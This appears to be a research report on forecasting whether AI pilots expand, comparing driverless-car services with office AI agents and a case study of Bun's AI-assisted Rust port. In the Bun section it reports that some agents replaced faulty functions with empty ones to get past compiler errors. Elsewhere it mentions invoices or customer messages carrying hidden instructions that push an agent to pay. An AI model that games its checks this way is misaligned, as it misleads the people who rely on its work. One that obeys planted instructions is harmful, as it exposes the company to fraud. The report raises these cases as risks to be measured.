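Newer models are clearly better at text-based reasoning that earlier ones handled poorly. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including many trick questions, on which nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested, the best of which had then scored 81.9%. Progress can also be very fast in a setting with clear rules. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

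AI agents have improved quickly at paid work from a very low level, but they still fall short of professionals on most projects. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the best rate was 15.8%. Part of the rise came from better scaffolds. A fairer comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both ran in the newer set-up. Fable 5's rate was almost twice as high, but it also had three times the budget per project, mostly because it costs more to run.

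The Princeton study found that consistency has improved less than accuracy. The best current models are still weak at visual perception and at handling soft or awkward objects. Nobody has repeated METR's maintainer review with this autumn's models, so the current gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer is unknown.

Tests of AI agents tend to hide progress because researchers leave out tasks that models already do well. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Keeping the task would have raised the best models' average. Humanity's First Exam likewise left out questions that older models always got right. A set of tests chosen this way will always contain things that AI cannot do reliably, however much models improve, so only repeated results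 on the same tasks can show whether a gap is closing.

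## Choosing indicators that predict expansion

Companies publish many figures about their pilots, but most would look much the same whether or not the system was about to expand to new routes or tasks. A forecaster needs figures that would differ between those two cases, each defined precisely enough that two people working from the same log would get the same number.

### Seven indicators and how to measure them

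| Indicator | How to measure it | Encouraging sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out success | Unaided success rate in the first weeks in a held-out setting, divided by the pilot's rate | A ratio near 1, with little growth in failures |
| Adaptation cost | Engineering hours, data and weeks for the second, third and each later setting | A steady fall |
| New kinds of failure | First-time kinds of failure per 1,000 trips or tasks | A fall within each setting, and only small jumps when a new one opens |
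| Human help | Answers from a person per 1,000 miles or tasks | A fall while the work stays as hard or gets harder |
| Spread | Success rate in the best setting minus that in the worst | A small gap |
| Removal of the supervisor | Share of work done with nobody in a position to prevent a failure | Removal in several unlike settings, without reversal |
| Liability | Who pays when the system fails unsupervised | The supplier |

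A company has to measure held-out success in the first weeks, because engineers soon start fixing whatever goes wrong, and the setting is then no longer held out. For the invoice agent at the German subsidiary, the ratio is 0.84. If its 80% success rate there came from only 100 invoices, the true ratio could be from about 0.75 to 0.92, so a company should test a few hundred.

It takes at least three settings to see a trend in the engineering hours needed to adapt a system to a new one. Suppose the first setting takes 1,000 hours, and the hours per setting fall by 20% each time the number of settings doubles. The second setting would take 800 hours, but a slightly easier city could produce the same drop without any trend. The hundredth would take about 230 hours if the trend held, compared with 1,000 if the hours never fell. These outcomes lead to very different businesses, and the result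 from the second setting can't distinguish between them.

New kinds of failure are easiest to track when counted over equal blocks of work. If the invoice agent fails in 12 new ways in its first 1,000 invoices, 5 in the second 1,000 and 2 in the third, its engineers are catching up. If the count then jumps to 15 at the subsidiary, little of that progress carried over.

Differences in measured success between settings can be mostly luck. If a system has a true success rate of 95% in all ten cities and is tested on 100 trips in each, the best and worst measured rates will typically differ by 6 or 7 percentage points by chance.

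Decisions to remove the supervisor or accept liability are informative, even though they aren't measurements, because they are expensive to get wrong. A supplier that refunds every misdirected payment has a strong reason to find out how often its agent misdirects them. Regulators can also change who is held responsible for a failure. Under California's 2026 rules, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation, according to the California DMV.

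Some popular indicators are much weaker: total miles or tasks, best-case success rates, polished demonstrations, money raised and announced launch dates. Totals still matter as the denominator of every rate, while launch dates reflect what a company hopes to do.

### California's disengagement reports

An official, public figure that seems comparable across companies can still mislead. From 2014 California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how many miles they drove and how often the cars "disengaged", which usually meant the safety driver took over. The number of miles per disengagement looks like a measure of ability. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures a selective snapshot but also the only standardised measure of the technology.

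Companies controlled both the miles and the disengagements used to calculate miles per disengagement. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 20,000 miles on easy roads and every 1,000 miles on hard ones. A company that drives 95% of its test miles on easy roads will report about 10,300 miles per disengagement, while one that drives 20% of them there will report about 1,200 with the same car.

The rules for counting takeovers were just as loose. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* quotes the original definition, which covered detected failures of the technology and takeovers that "the safe operation of the vehicle requires", so someone had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine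 ones. If the company on easy roads reported only the one in five takeovers it judged necessary, and the other company reported all of them, the first would look over 40 times better.

The metric also gave companies bad incentives. The law firm Fenwick argues that it rewarded testing in easier conditions and favoured road miles over more informative simulation. *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) adds that it could push companies into unsafe behaviour. A safety driver who knows that each takeover will appear in a public report may wait too long to take over.

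The reports left out much of the driving that mattered most. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that they omitted simulation, testing in other states and everything done under deployment permits. Once a company received a deployment permit, its best-proven driving could drop out of the report while its tests of new vehicles and harder streets stayed in, so its published rate might get worse because it had succeeded. The last full year of reports covered just over 9 million test miles across all companies. By March 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving about that far every 16 days.

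California DMV said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but readers had little else to compare. The department has now dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The proposed definition of hard braking was a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

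These are better measures, particularly immobilisations, which the department proposed to collect from deployed cars as well as test cars. All of them will still depend partly on where a company drives. The rule on system failures also leaves out precautionary takeovers, some of which prevent crashes. Companies had asked for this exclusion to avoid reporting routine events, but forecasters will now have less information about near misses.

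### The indicators at five moments

The history of driverless services allows a rough test. The table shows the information publicly available at five moments, and whether service without a supervisor expanded to new areas or conditions in the following year.

| | Waymo, October 2020 | Cruise, September 2023 | Waymo, February 2024 | Aurora, May 2025 | Tesla, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
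| Held-out success, human help, spread | No usable figures | No usable figures | No usable figures | No usable figures | No usable figures |
| Adaptation cost | No second driverless area | Two cities in about 90 days | San Francisco driverless about a year after testing began | No second route | No second driverless city |
| New kinds of failure | No rate published | No rate, but a crash with a fire engine and a halved fleet | No rate published | No rate published | No rate; crash descriptions redacted |
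| Supervisor | Removed, with some due to return | Removed in several cities | Removed in Phoenix and San Francisco | Removed, then an observer aboard | Removal just begun in Austin |
| Liability | Operating company | Operating company | Operating company | Operating company | Operating company |
| What followed | No new driverless area | All driverless service stopped | Open to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles | Night driving and a second route | Seven more driverless cities by November |

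The most important result is in the first row. No company had published the figures an outsider would need to calculate its success in a new city, how often humans helped its systems, or the gap between its best and worst areas. Cruise's figure for human help became public only in November 2023, after its cars had stopped operating. The indicators that seem most likely to predict expansion therefore remain untested on these cases.

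Removal of the supervisor was the easiest indicator to observe. A forecaster who predicted expansion whenever a company began carrying passengers or freight with nobody supervising would have been right three times out of five, and wrong about Waymo in 2020 and Cruise in 2023. A stricter forecaster might have waited until a company had removed the supervisor in two dissimilar places. That rule would have been right about Waymo both times but wrong about Cruise, Aurora and Tesla, which started later with better AI.

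Launch speed was a misleading indicator for Cruise. The number of weeks a launch takes is a poor measure of adaptation because it omits the hours of work and the quality of the result. In September 2023, Cruise's halved fleet was a better indicator, because a regulator had reviewed the company's failures and restricted its service. California's new rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather it drives, so forecasters should have more such indicators.

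Whether a company met its announced dates was an even worse predictor of expansion. Cruise met its dates but its service closed, while Tesla missed Musk's 2025 target by a wide margin and its service then spread quickly. Funding was not a reliable predictor either, since General Motors was still paying for Cruise in September 2023.

Liability was the same in every column, because the company that built the system also ran the service and was the first to face claims. Liability may help distinguish these services from driver assistance, where the person at the wheel remains responsible, but it cannot be used to rank robotaxi companies.

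Five cases are far too few to prove much. A forecaster who tossed a coin for each would have an even chance of getting at least three right. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence after trying several indicators. If seven indicators were no better than independent coin tosses, there would be a 20% chance that at least one got all five cases right. Two of the cases also concern the same company. Anyone who fills in such a table today already knows what happened, which makes the fire engine seem more important than it may have seemed at the time.

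### Which business agents reach regular use

Business software offers many more cases, though researchers know less about each. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. It also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots.

Most of these agents had little autonomy. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 set the sequence of tasks in advance and let the agent decide only how to complete each one. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them. Others had to pass checks in an isolated copy of those systems before their changes went live.

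An agent can therefore reach regular use while a person still supervises it, which a driverless taxi service by definition cannot. For business agents, how much help the agent gets is more informative than whether it gets any. Two of the interviewed teams had another model score the agent's confidence in each answer, sent the doubtful answers to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. A company that does this can read its help rate from the log and use the sample to tell whether that rate is too low.

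Two other findings from Pan and colleagues bear on adaptation cost. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke the instructions and tests they had built around its predecessor. Also, 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers, so they relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Such teams would struggle to measure held-out success.

The study describes systems that survived and has no comparison group of failed pilots. Research prototypes took more steps without human intervention than deployed systems did. Teams may tighten control before release, or loosely controlled agents may never be released. Either would make frequent intervention common among deployed agents. The samples were small and drawn partly from the researchers' professional networks. The finding that 74% of teams rely on human evaluation comes from 31 answers, so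 the true share could easily be 60% or 85%. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, before the current models.

Newer surveys suggest that large companies have moved ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. At companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The share reporting any effect on operating profit also stayed the same, at 37%, even though use at large companies had grown.

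Surveys about plans deserve less weight. For *State of AI in the Enterprise*, Deloitte (2026) surveyed 3,235 leaders in August and September 2025. It found that 25% had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, while 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. Such expectations can prove too high. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share later reported that it had.

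A fall in one survey needs similar care. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, in July, 75% of respondents using autonomous agents either let them make some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. If each round had only about 50 such respondents, chance could nearly explain the drop. The figure also combines companies that already let agents make some changes without review with companies that only plan to, and only the first group gives forecasters real evidence.

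The surveys agree most about adaptation cost. Deloitte explains that a small team can run a pilot on cleaned data, separate from other systems, while regular use requires integration, security reviews, monitoring and maintenance. Work that a company expects to take three months can take 18. In a separate Deloitte survey on agents, 67% said integration was too costly and complex. According to AI News, 38% of respondents to a survey by OutSystems, which sells software development tools, named older systems as the main reason projects stall after the pilot. Vendors and consultants earn money from solving this problem, but Pan and colleagues heard the same complaint from engineers.

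Continued use may be a helpful extra indicator for tools that employees are free to ignore. BCG reports that about 73% of users at leading companies were still using generative AI tools after six months, compared with 36% at typical ones. Some of this gap is circular, since a company where people use the tools is more likely to count as a leader. Breadth of deployment looks less useful. CIO Dive reports that the share of companies that could show their boards business value from AI fell from 32% to 23% during 2026, as many tried to apply it everywhere at once. The early adopters interviewed in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) had moved towards fewer, more targeted projects and stricter measurement of results.

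### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *MIT report* that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. That figure has shaped opinion about business pilots more than all the surveys above. Investors took it as a verdict on AI as a whole and sold shares, though that was "not exactly what the research said", as Fortune (2025) pointed out days later.

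*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the share of organisations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool, shown below. The last column is derived from the others.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Success among those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
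| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The report's "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions" counts every organisation that had not successfully implemented a task-specific tool, and most of those had never tried one. Among organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. Rob Wiblin, of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, made this correction in 2026 and traced the mistake to the report itself.

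Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. By this definition, a tool that staff used daily but that only broke even could have counted as a failure. Elsewhere, their report defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, which is an easier standard to meet. The researchers measured returns six months after the pilot and acknowledged that this might be too soon for complex systems.

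The percentages appear to come from interviews with only 52 organisations, so 5% would be two or three of them. If three of about ten organisations succeeded with their pilots, the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. Wiblin also objects that the researchers were developing or selling the kind of agent systems the report recommends. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School, who asked the project to release its full data or retract the report.

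The corrected 25% is also flawed because it counts organisations, not pilots. A company with ten pilots and one success would count as a success. The success rate per pilot could be lower, so Wiblin goes too far in concluding that a quarter of custom applications quickly turn a profit. The interviewers did ask how many pilots each organisation had launched and how many it had deployed at scale, which are the two totals a forecaster would want.

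S&P Global (2025) comes closer to a failure rate per pilot. It found that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proof-of-concept projects before production, and that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives had risen from 17% to 42%. These rates are high, but well below 95%. Some of the failures had little to do with the AI. Participants in *The GenAI Divide* most often cited people's unwillingness to adopt new tools as a barrier, followed by concern about the quality of the output.

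### Ranking the indicators

The ranking below combines evidence from driverless services, tests of AI models and business surveys. The levels of confidence are judgements, because nobody has tested all seven indicators on a large set of pilots.

| Rank | Indicator | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out success | Fairly high | It measures transfer directly, and model tests show how far pilot scores can differ from it; driverless companies have not published it |
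| 2 | Adaptation cost over three or more settings | Moderate | Waymo's shrinking launch times and the business surveys support it; Cruise shows that speed alone can mislead |
| 3 | Removal of the supervisor in unlike settings | Moderate for vehicles, low for office agents | It is hard to fake, but gave no warning about Cruise and came late for Tesla |
| 4 | Human help per unit of work | Moderate | It affects costs directly, but companies count it differently |
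| 5 | New kinds of failure | Low to moderate | It can warn of trouble early, but depends on how engineers sort failures |
| 6 | Spread between settings | Low | Small samples produce a spread by chance, and few companies publish results by setting |
| 7 | Liability | Low | It was the same in all five driving cases |
| 8 | Total miles, best-case rates, demonstrations, money and launch dates | Very low | They look similar for pilots that spread and pilots that stop |

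A company buying an office agent can collect most of the top four indicators itself, and should make the supplier agree to a held-out test before signing the contract. Someone forecasting a robotaxi service from outside will usually see only the time between launches and whether anyone is in the driver's seat. These are the crudest forms of the second and third indicators, so the forecaster should give a wider range of outcomes.

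## Deciding how far self-driving is a guide to software agents

Forecasters often use the record of driverless services to think about AI agents. Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to carrying riders from outside the company in four cities. Whether the buyer of an AI agent that processes invoices should expect a similar wait depends on what slowed the cars and how many of those obstacles also exist in office work.

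Dolgov addressed this question in a 2026 talk at Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* gives the talk's title as *Seven Lessons from Building Physical AI*. According to Summify's machine-made summary, Dolgov named four gaps between physical and digital AI. A driving error can kill someone, while a digital error may only mean trying again. A car has to decide within milliseconds. It has no equivalent of the internet to learn from. It also needs very high confidence from its first day, while a digital product can improve with user feedback.

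Expansion also depends on whether anyone can undo an error and on how much hardware and permission each new place requires. Agent tasks vary so much on all six factors that a forecaster has to compare each task with driving separately.

### The cost of an error and the chance to undo it

How many nines of reliability a task needs depends on what a failure costs. If an agent saves s on each task and a failure costs c, running it unsupervised pays only if its failure rate is below s/c.

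Suppose the invoice agent saves $4 of a clerk's time per invoice. If a wrong accounting code costs $40 to fix, the company would break even with that mistake on one invoice in ten. If paying a fraudster costs $20,000, it would break even at one in 5,000.

The public holds cars to a much stricter standard than breaking even. If a ride were worth $20 and a company counted a death as a $10 million loss, the company would break even at one death per 500,000 rides. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers make about 18 million five-mile trips per death. The standard therefore also depends on how well people already do the job, and clerks make mistakes far more often than drivers cause fatal crashes.

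An error costs less if someone can reverse it in time. If the company holds every payment to a new bank account for a day and catches nine in ten of the fraudulent ones, the average loss from a fraudulent payment falls to about $2,000, and the tolerable error rate rises to one in 500. The delay is worth as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate, and is probably much quicker to arrange. A similar delay wouldn't help with driving, because nobody can reverse a collision.

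Software agents have more in common with self-driving cars when the results of their work are hard to reverse, as with payments, sent emails, leaked records and medicines that a patient has swallowed. Draft reports, spreadsheet entries and unreleased code are easy to reverse.

### Time to react

At 65 mph a car covers 95 feet a second. Dolgov told Collison that Waymo runs nothing in the cloud in real time, so everything needed for driving has to fit on the car's own computer. Waymo trains large models elsewhere, then distils them by training smaller, faster models to imitate them. The podcast Latent Space describes the same constraint for vehicles in general: models in a data centre can be huge and slow, but those on board need to be small, use little power and respond within milliseconds.

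Most office agents can use the largest model available and take several minutes over a task. The company can also run the task twice or have another model check the result. Human help is more effective than it is in driving, because a clerk who answers an agent's question an hour later can still stop a wrong payment. Agents that talk to customers by phone, trade shares or respond to cyberattacks have much less time, so self-driving is a better guide to them.

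### Data and ease of checking

Waymo had to collect its driving data with cars, while language models could learn programming, physics and law from existing text. The shortage of driving data eased as the service grew. Buteau reports Dolgov as saying that Waymo took roughly 15 years to drive its first 100 million driverless miles and about seven months for the next 100 million.

Office work also has data shortages, because nobody publishes a company's unwritten agreements with its suppliers or a manager's reasons for overruling a clerk. An agent that needs this knowledge starts out rather like a car in a new city, although it can work through a year of old records in a day.

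Checking is also harder when other people react to the system. Waymo found that replaying recorded drives was not enough, because recorded traffic does not react when the car under test brakes or swerves. It relies on simulations in which the other vehicles respond. A company can test an agent on last year's invoices because an invoice stays the same whatever the agent does. But if a refund agent asks a customer a question that the human employee never asked, the rest of the old chat log no longer fits, and the company needs real customers or a good simulation of them.

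Some results are easy to check. A computer can confirm that a program passes its tests or that two accounts balance. It is much harder to confirm that a hotel was the best available at the price, or that a patient received the right drug.

### Hardware, permits and uncooperative people

Adding a driverless ride may require another car, with sensors that work in the local winter, whereas adding a language model session requires only computing power. When Patel raised this point, Karpathy agreed that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical and said he would expect much faster adoption. In an office, the closest equivalent to local hardware is the customer's old software, which companies already complain about when they try to connect agents to it.

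Most office work needs no permit, but prescribing does, and Utah's authorisation of Nolla's acne service does not allow the company to treat patients in Nevada. A medical agent may therefore have to expand state by state even if its software works equally well everywhere.

People also interfere. Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) reports that Dolgov named the messy physical world, where people don't follow the rules, as one source of difficulty. Karpathy asked what the software equivalent of people putting a cone on a Waymo would be. One plausible answer is an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to pay at once. Office work may be harder than driving in this respect, because an agent that can spend money will attract professional criminals rather than the occasional prankster.

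### The case for expecting a similar delay

Karpathy told Patel that serious software needs the same march of nines as driving because the possible harm from software is "almost unbounded". A lot of casual programming can go wrong harmlessly, he said, but a mistake in production code could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He added that software engineering is broader than driving, which is only one of thousands of things people do.

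Patel estimated that a human driver makes about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and observed that a coding agent would produce seven years' worth of output in much less time. If a thousand copies each made one serious mistake in seven years of work, together they would make one about every two and a half days.

Karpathy's comparison with self-driving is a good argument against judging an agent by a short pilot. It is a weaker reason to expect delays, because a software company can release a change to 1% of its users, watch for problems and withdraw it. The comparison holds best for leaks and deletions, which do their damage before the company can withdraw the change.

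The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform most fields over decades, because invention is only the start. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into new methods, the products built on them, early adoption and later adaptation. He describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. According to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, organisations take time to integrate AI even when everyone has instant access to the tools.

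Safety is one of their reasons for expecting delay. Prospect magazine reports that they studied hospital trials of AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that these systems often failed in real use. They also cite the unusual situations that made self-driving cars take far longer than people expected.

Their evidence supports caution about using agents in medicine more than about using them to process invoices. Their timescale also applies to whole fields, so a single company could still expand an agent within months. Even if one insurer automates its claims this year, the industry may need 20 years to reorganise around the technology.

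In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. But in a version with the same title on the forum LessWrong, the writer accepts that AI's capability is ahead of its reliability and that adoption is slow where safety is critical. The two sides disagree about how large AI's effects will eventually be, which matters less for forecasting the next two years of a pilot.

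### Reasons to expect faster expansion

Patel argued that driving took so long partly because engineers also had to solve perception and common sense, and that today's general models provide much of both. If so, putting an agent into a new field would be like taking a current driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not fully convinced. He said models still had many gaps and did not offer "magical generalization" out of the box.

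Since that exchange in October 2025, the evidence has shifted towards Patel's view. A general language model has learned to do several physical tasks with a simulated humanoid after a little practice. Driverless expansion has also sped up, and Waymo now opens some cities in months rather than years. Even if agents follow the path of driverless cars, the recent years of that path are the better guide for a system built on current models.

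Companies can also test fixes faster for software agents than for cars. Waymo may need hundreds of encounters with stopped school buses to confirm that a correction works, while the invoice agent's engineers can take an afternoon to rerun every invoice that caused trouble. Instant updates, which people often cite, are a less clear advantage because cars receive software updates too.

The strongest reason to doubt self-driving as a guide to software agents is that many agents can retry with little loss, while a car has to get through a junction safely the first time.

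### The Bun port and its tests

Bun is a program that runs and builds software written in JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, another programming language, and had crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. The work took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

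To prepare, he spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, had agents analyse how long the program needed each piece of memory, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two reviewed the result and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers had instructions to look for faults and saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it.

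The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents finished writing the translation in about two days, but nothing worked at that point. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some agents responded by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. Making the translation work took most of the 11 days.

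Bun's existing tests made this possible. They were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the Zig one. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made 1.39 million individual checks. The Rust version had been through two reviews, the compiler and a round of local testing before it first ran on the project's automated testing system. It still failed 972 of roughly 4,170 test files, or 23%. Two days later 23 files were failing, and soon afterwards none were. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and nobody had deleted or skipped any.

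Without the tests, Sumner would have had a program that compiled and looked plausible but was wrong in hundreds of places. The agents also used the tests to decide where to look next, which one engineer could hardly have done for 64 of them.

But the agents were working to pass these tests, so a perfect score doesn't show how well the port handles cases outside them. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked before the port broke after it. In one, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used at least 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. In another, a line of code ran in the developers' version but was missing from the version for users. Both faults resemble what happens when a pilot expands, because the test conditions were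 smaller than real use in the first case and slightly different from it in the second.

Gaining confidence in the program took longer than writing it. Sumner merged the code on 14 May but did not consider it ready for release. His team ran 11 rounds of security review and fed Bun's parsers automatically generated inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, switched to the new version in June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, ordinary users could still get it only as a preview. Driverless services also have a working system long before anyone can responsibly rely on it, but for Bun the gap was weeks rather than years.

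Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days of the port and repeatedly changed their instructions. Willison (2026) called the work "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The port cost about $165,000 at list prices, or around $10 an hour for each of the 64 copies if all of them ran throughout. Sumner could stop paying for the copies on the last day, but a robotaxi company cannot enlarge its fleet for 11 days on those terms.

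How far this result transfers to other software depends on whether a computer can check that the output is correct. A company translating an old payroll program may have few tests, but it can run both versions on the same data and compare the payslips. A company that wants an agent to design a new payroll program has no old version to compare it with, so this result is much weaker evidence that an agent can do that job.

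### Four tasks compared with driving

| Task | Cost of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Ease of checking | How well the driving record applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code that has good tests | Low before release | Yes, by restoring the old version | High | Poorly until release, then partly |
| Customer refunds | Usually small, but one mistake can spread | Wrong refusals, yes; overpayments, seldom | Moderate | Partly |
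| Medical prescribing | Occasionally fatal | Only before the patient takes the drug | Low | Well, apart from time to react |
| Unsupervised purchasing | Up to the spending limit | Depends on the seller | Low to moderate | Well for large or final purchases, poorly for small returnable ones |

The danger with refunds is that the same mistake can be repeated many times. If a customer finds a sentence that persuades the agent to pay $50 and posts it online, 10,000 successful uses could cost the company $500,000. The effect of the San Francisco power cut on Waymo's fleet is a better guide to this risk than the years Waymo needed to reach new cities.

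Prescribing may be slower to automate than driving in one respect, because people see a crash at once, while harm from a wrong drug can take months to appear and may look like the illness itself. A company could treat thousands of patients before it had reliable evidence about the first hundred. But a physician usually has time to check a prescription before the patient takes anything, so a medical service can expand under supervision much more safely than a self-driving service can.

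Collison called agents that buy things without human intervention "driverless commerce" in a message promoting Stripe, the payments company he co-founded, which sells tools for such purchases. The phrase fits best when the agent can spend without limit. If each purchase is capped at $100 and one in 100 is bad, the average direct loss can't exceed $1 a purchase. With a $10,000 cap, the same agent could lose an average of $100 a purchase, and would have to cut its error rate to one in 10,000 to bring that limit back to $1. Success at the lower cap is also weak evidence of success at the higher one, because criminals have reason to try harder when they can steal more.

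## Making the forecast, with a worked example

People have made public forecasts about self-driving cars for more than ten years, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. Most early forecasters expected too much progress, but some recent sceptics have expected too little.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Bloomberg News' *Musk* (2019) reported the promise as a million Teslas fully capable of driving themselves. These claims differ because a car that can drive itself may never carry a paying passenger.

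The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied with a forecast that anyone could check. He proposed counting the Tesla taxis that, on 31 December 2020, had no safety driver, took paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and shared ordinary streets with human drivers. "My prediction: zero," he wrote, and he was right. Tesla first offered public rides without a monitor five years later. In November 2026 it had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), though some may not be carrying passengers yet.

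Musk was one of many executives whose forecasts failed. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts by industry executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's scoring none had come true.

Waymo's 2018 vehicle orders also look like failed forecasts, though they were worded more carefully. In March, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that "up to 20,000" I-PACE cars would join Waymo's fleet in the first two years of production, "serving a potential one million trips per day". Fortune (2018) reported that Waymo ordered 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler two months later, without giving a completion date.

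More than eight years later, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in total (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September 2026 it gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, where roughly half its fleet works (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A forecaster should treat an order for "up to" 20,000 cars as a maximum, not as the expected number. Waymo's latest plan is easier to score. The company reportedly wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of this month and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

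In early 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified. In *self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) says he had put the probability at 60%. Looking back, he thought that 30% to 40% would have been reasonable on the evidence of 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

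When a reader then asked for a new forecast, Christiano gave a median of two and a half years for 10 of the 50 largest US cities, or early 2026. Waymo took its first public riders in its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026, though only from a waiting list. Houston became its tenth area open to everyone on 20 August. Both dates would be later without Orlando, which is not among the 50 largest cities. Even so, his second forecast was much better than his first, probably because by 2023 he could see a working service and only had to judge how fast it would spread.

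### Sceptics overtaken by events

In January 2024, soon after Cruise stopped its driverless service, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said that sceptics may have felt "ultimately validated". By the end of that year, Waymo had opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Brooks has the best public record among the sceptics, because he dated his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He correctly predicted that driverless taxi services would not reach 10 major US cities before 2025. He also predicted that no major US city would have a service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area" before 2032. In his 2025 update, he admitted that Waymo had something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years early. He did not count the forecast as wrong,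 because people sometimes help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop exactly where a passenger asks.

Brooks has a point about what companies promised in 2018, when "driverless" usually meant that no human would help the car. But he has since relaxed his definition to allow remote help when judging another forecast, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless services before 2028. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he calls that forecast correct 18 months early. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 forecast, it would very probably have failed in 2024.

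The 50-city forecast still looks likely to hold. Brooks reasoned that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in a year to reach 50. Waymo has already reached 15 metropolitan areas, so it would now need to slightly more than triple.

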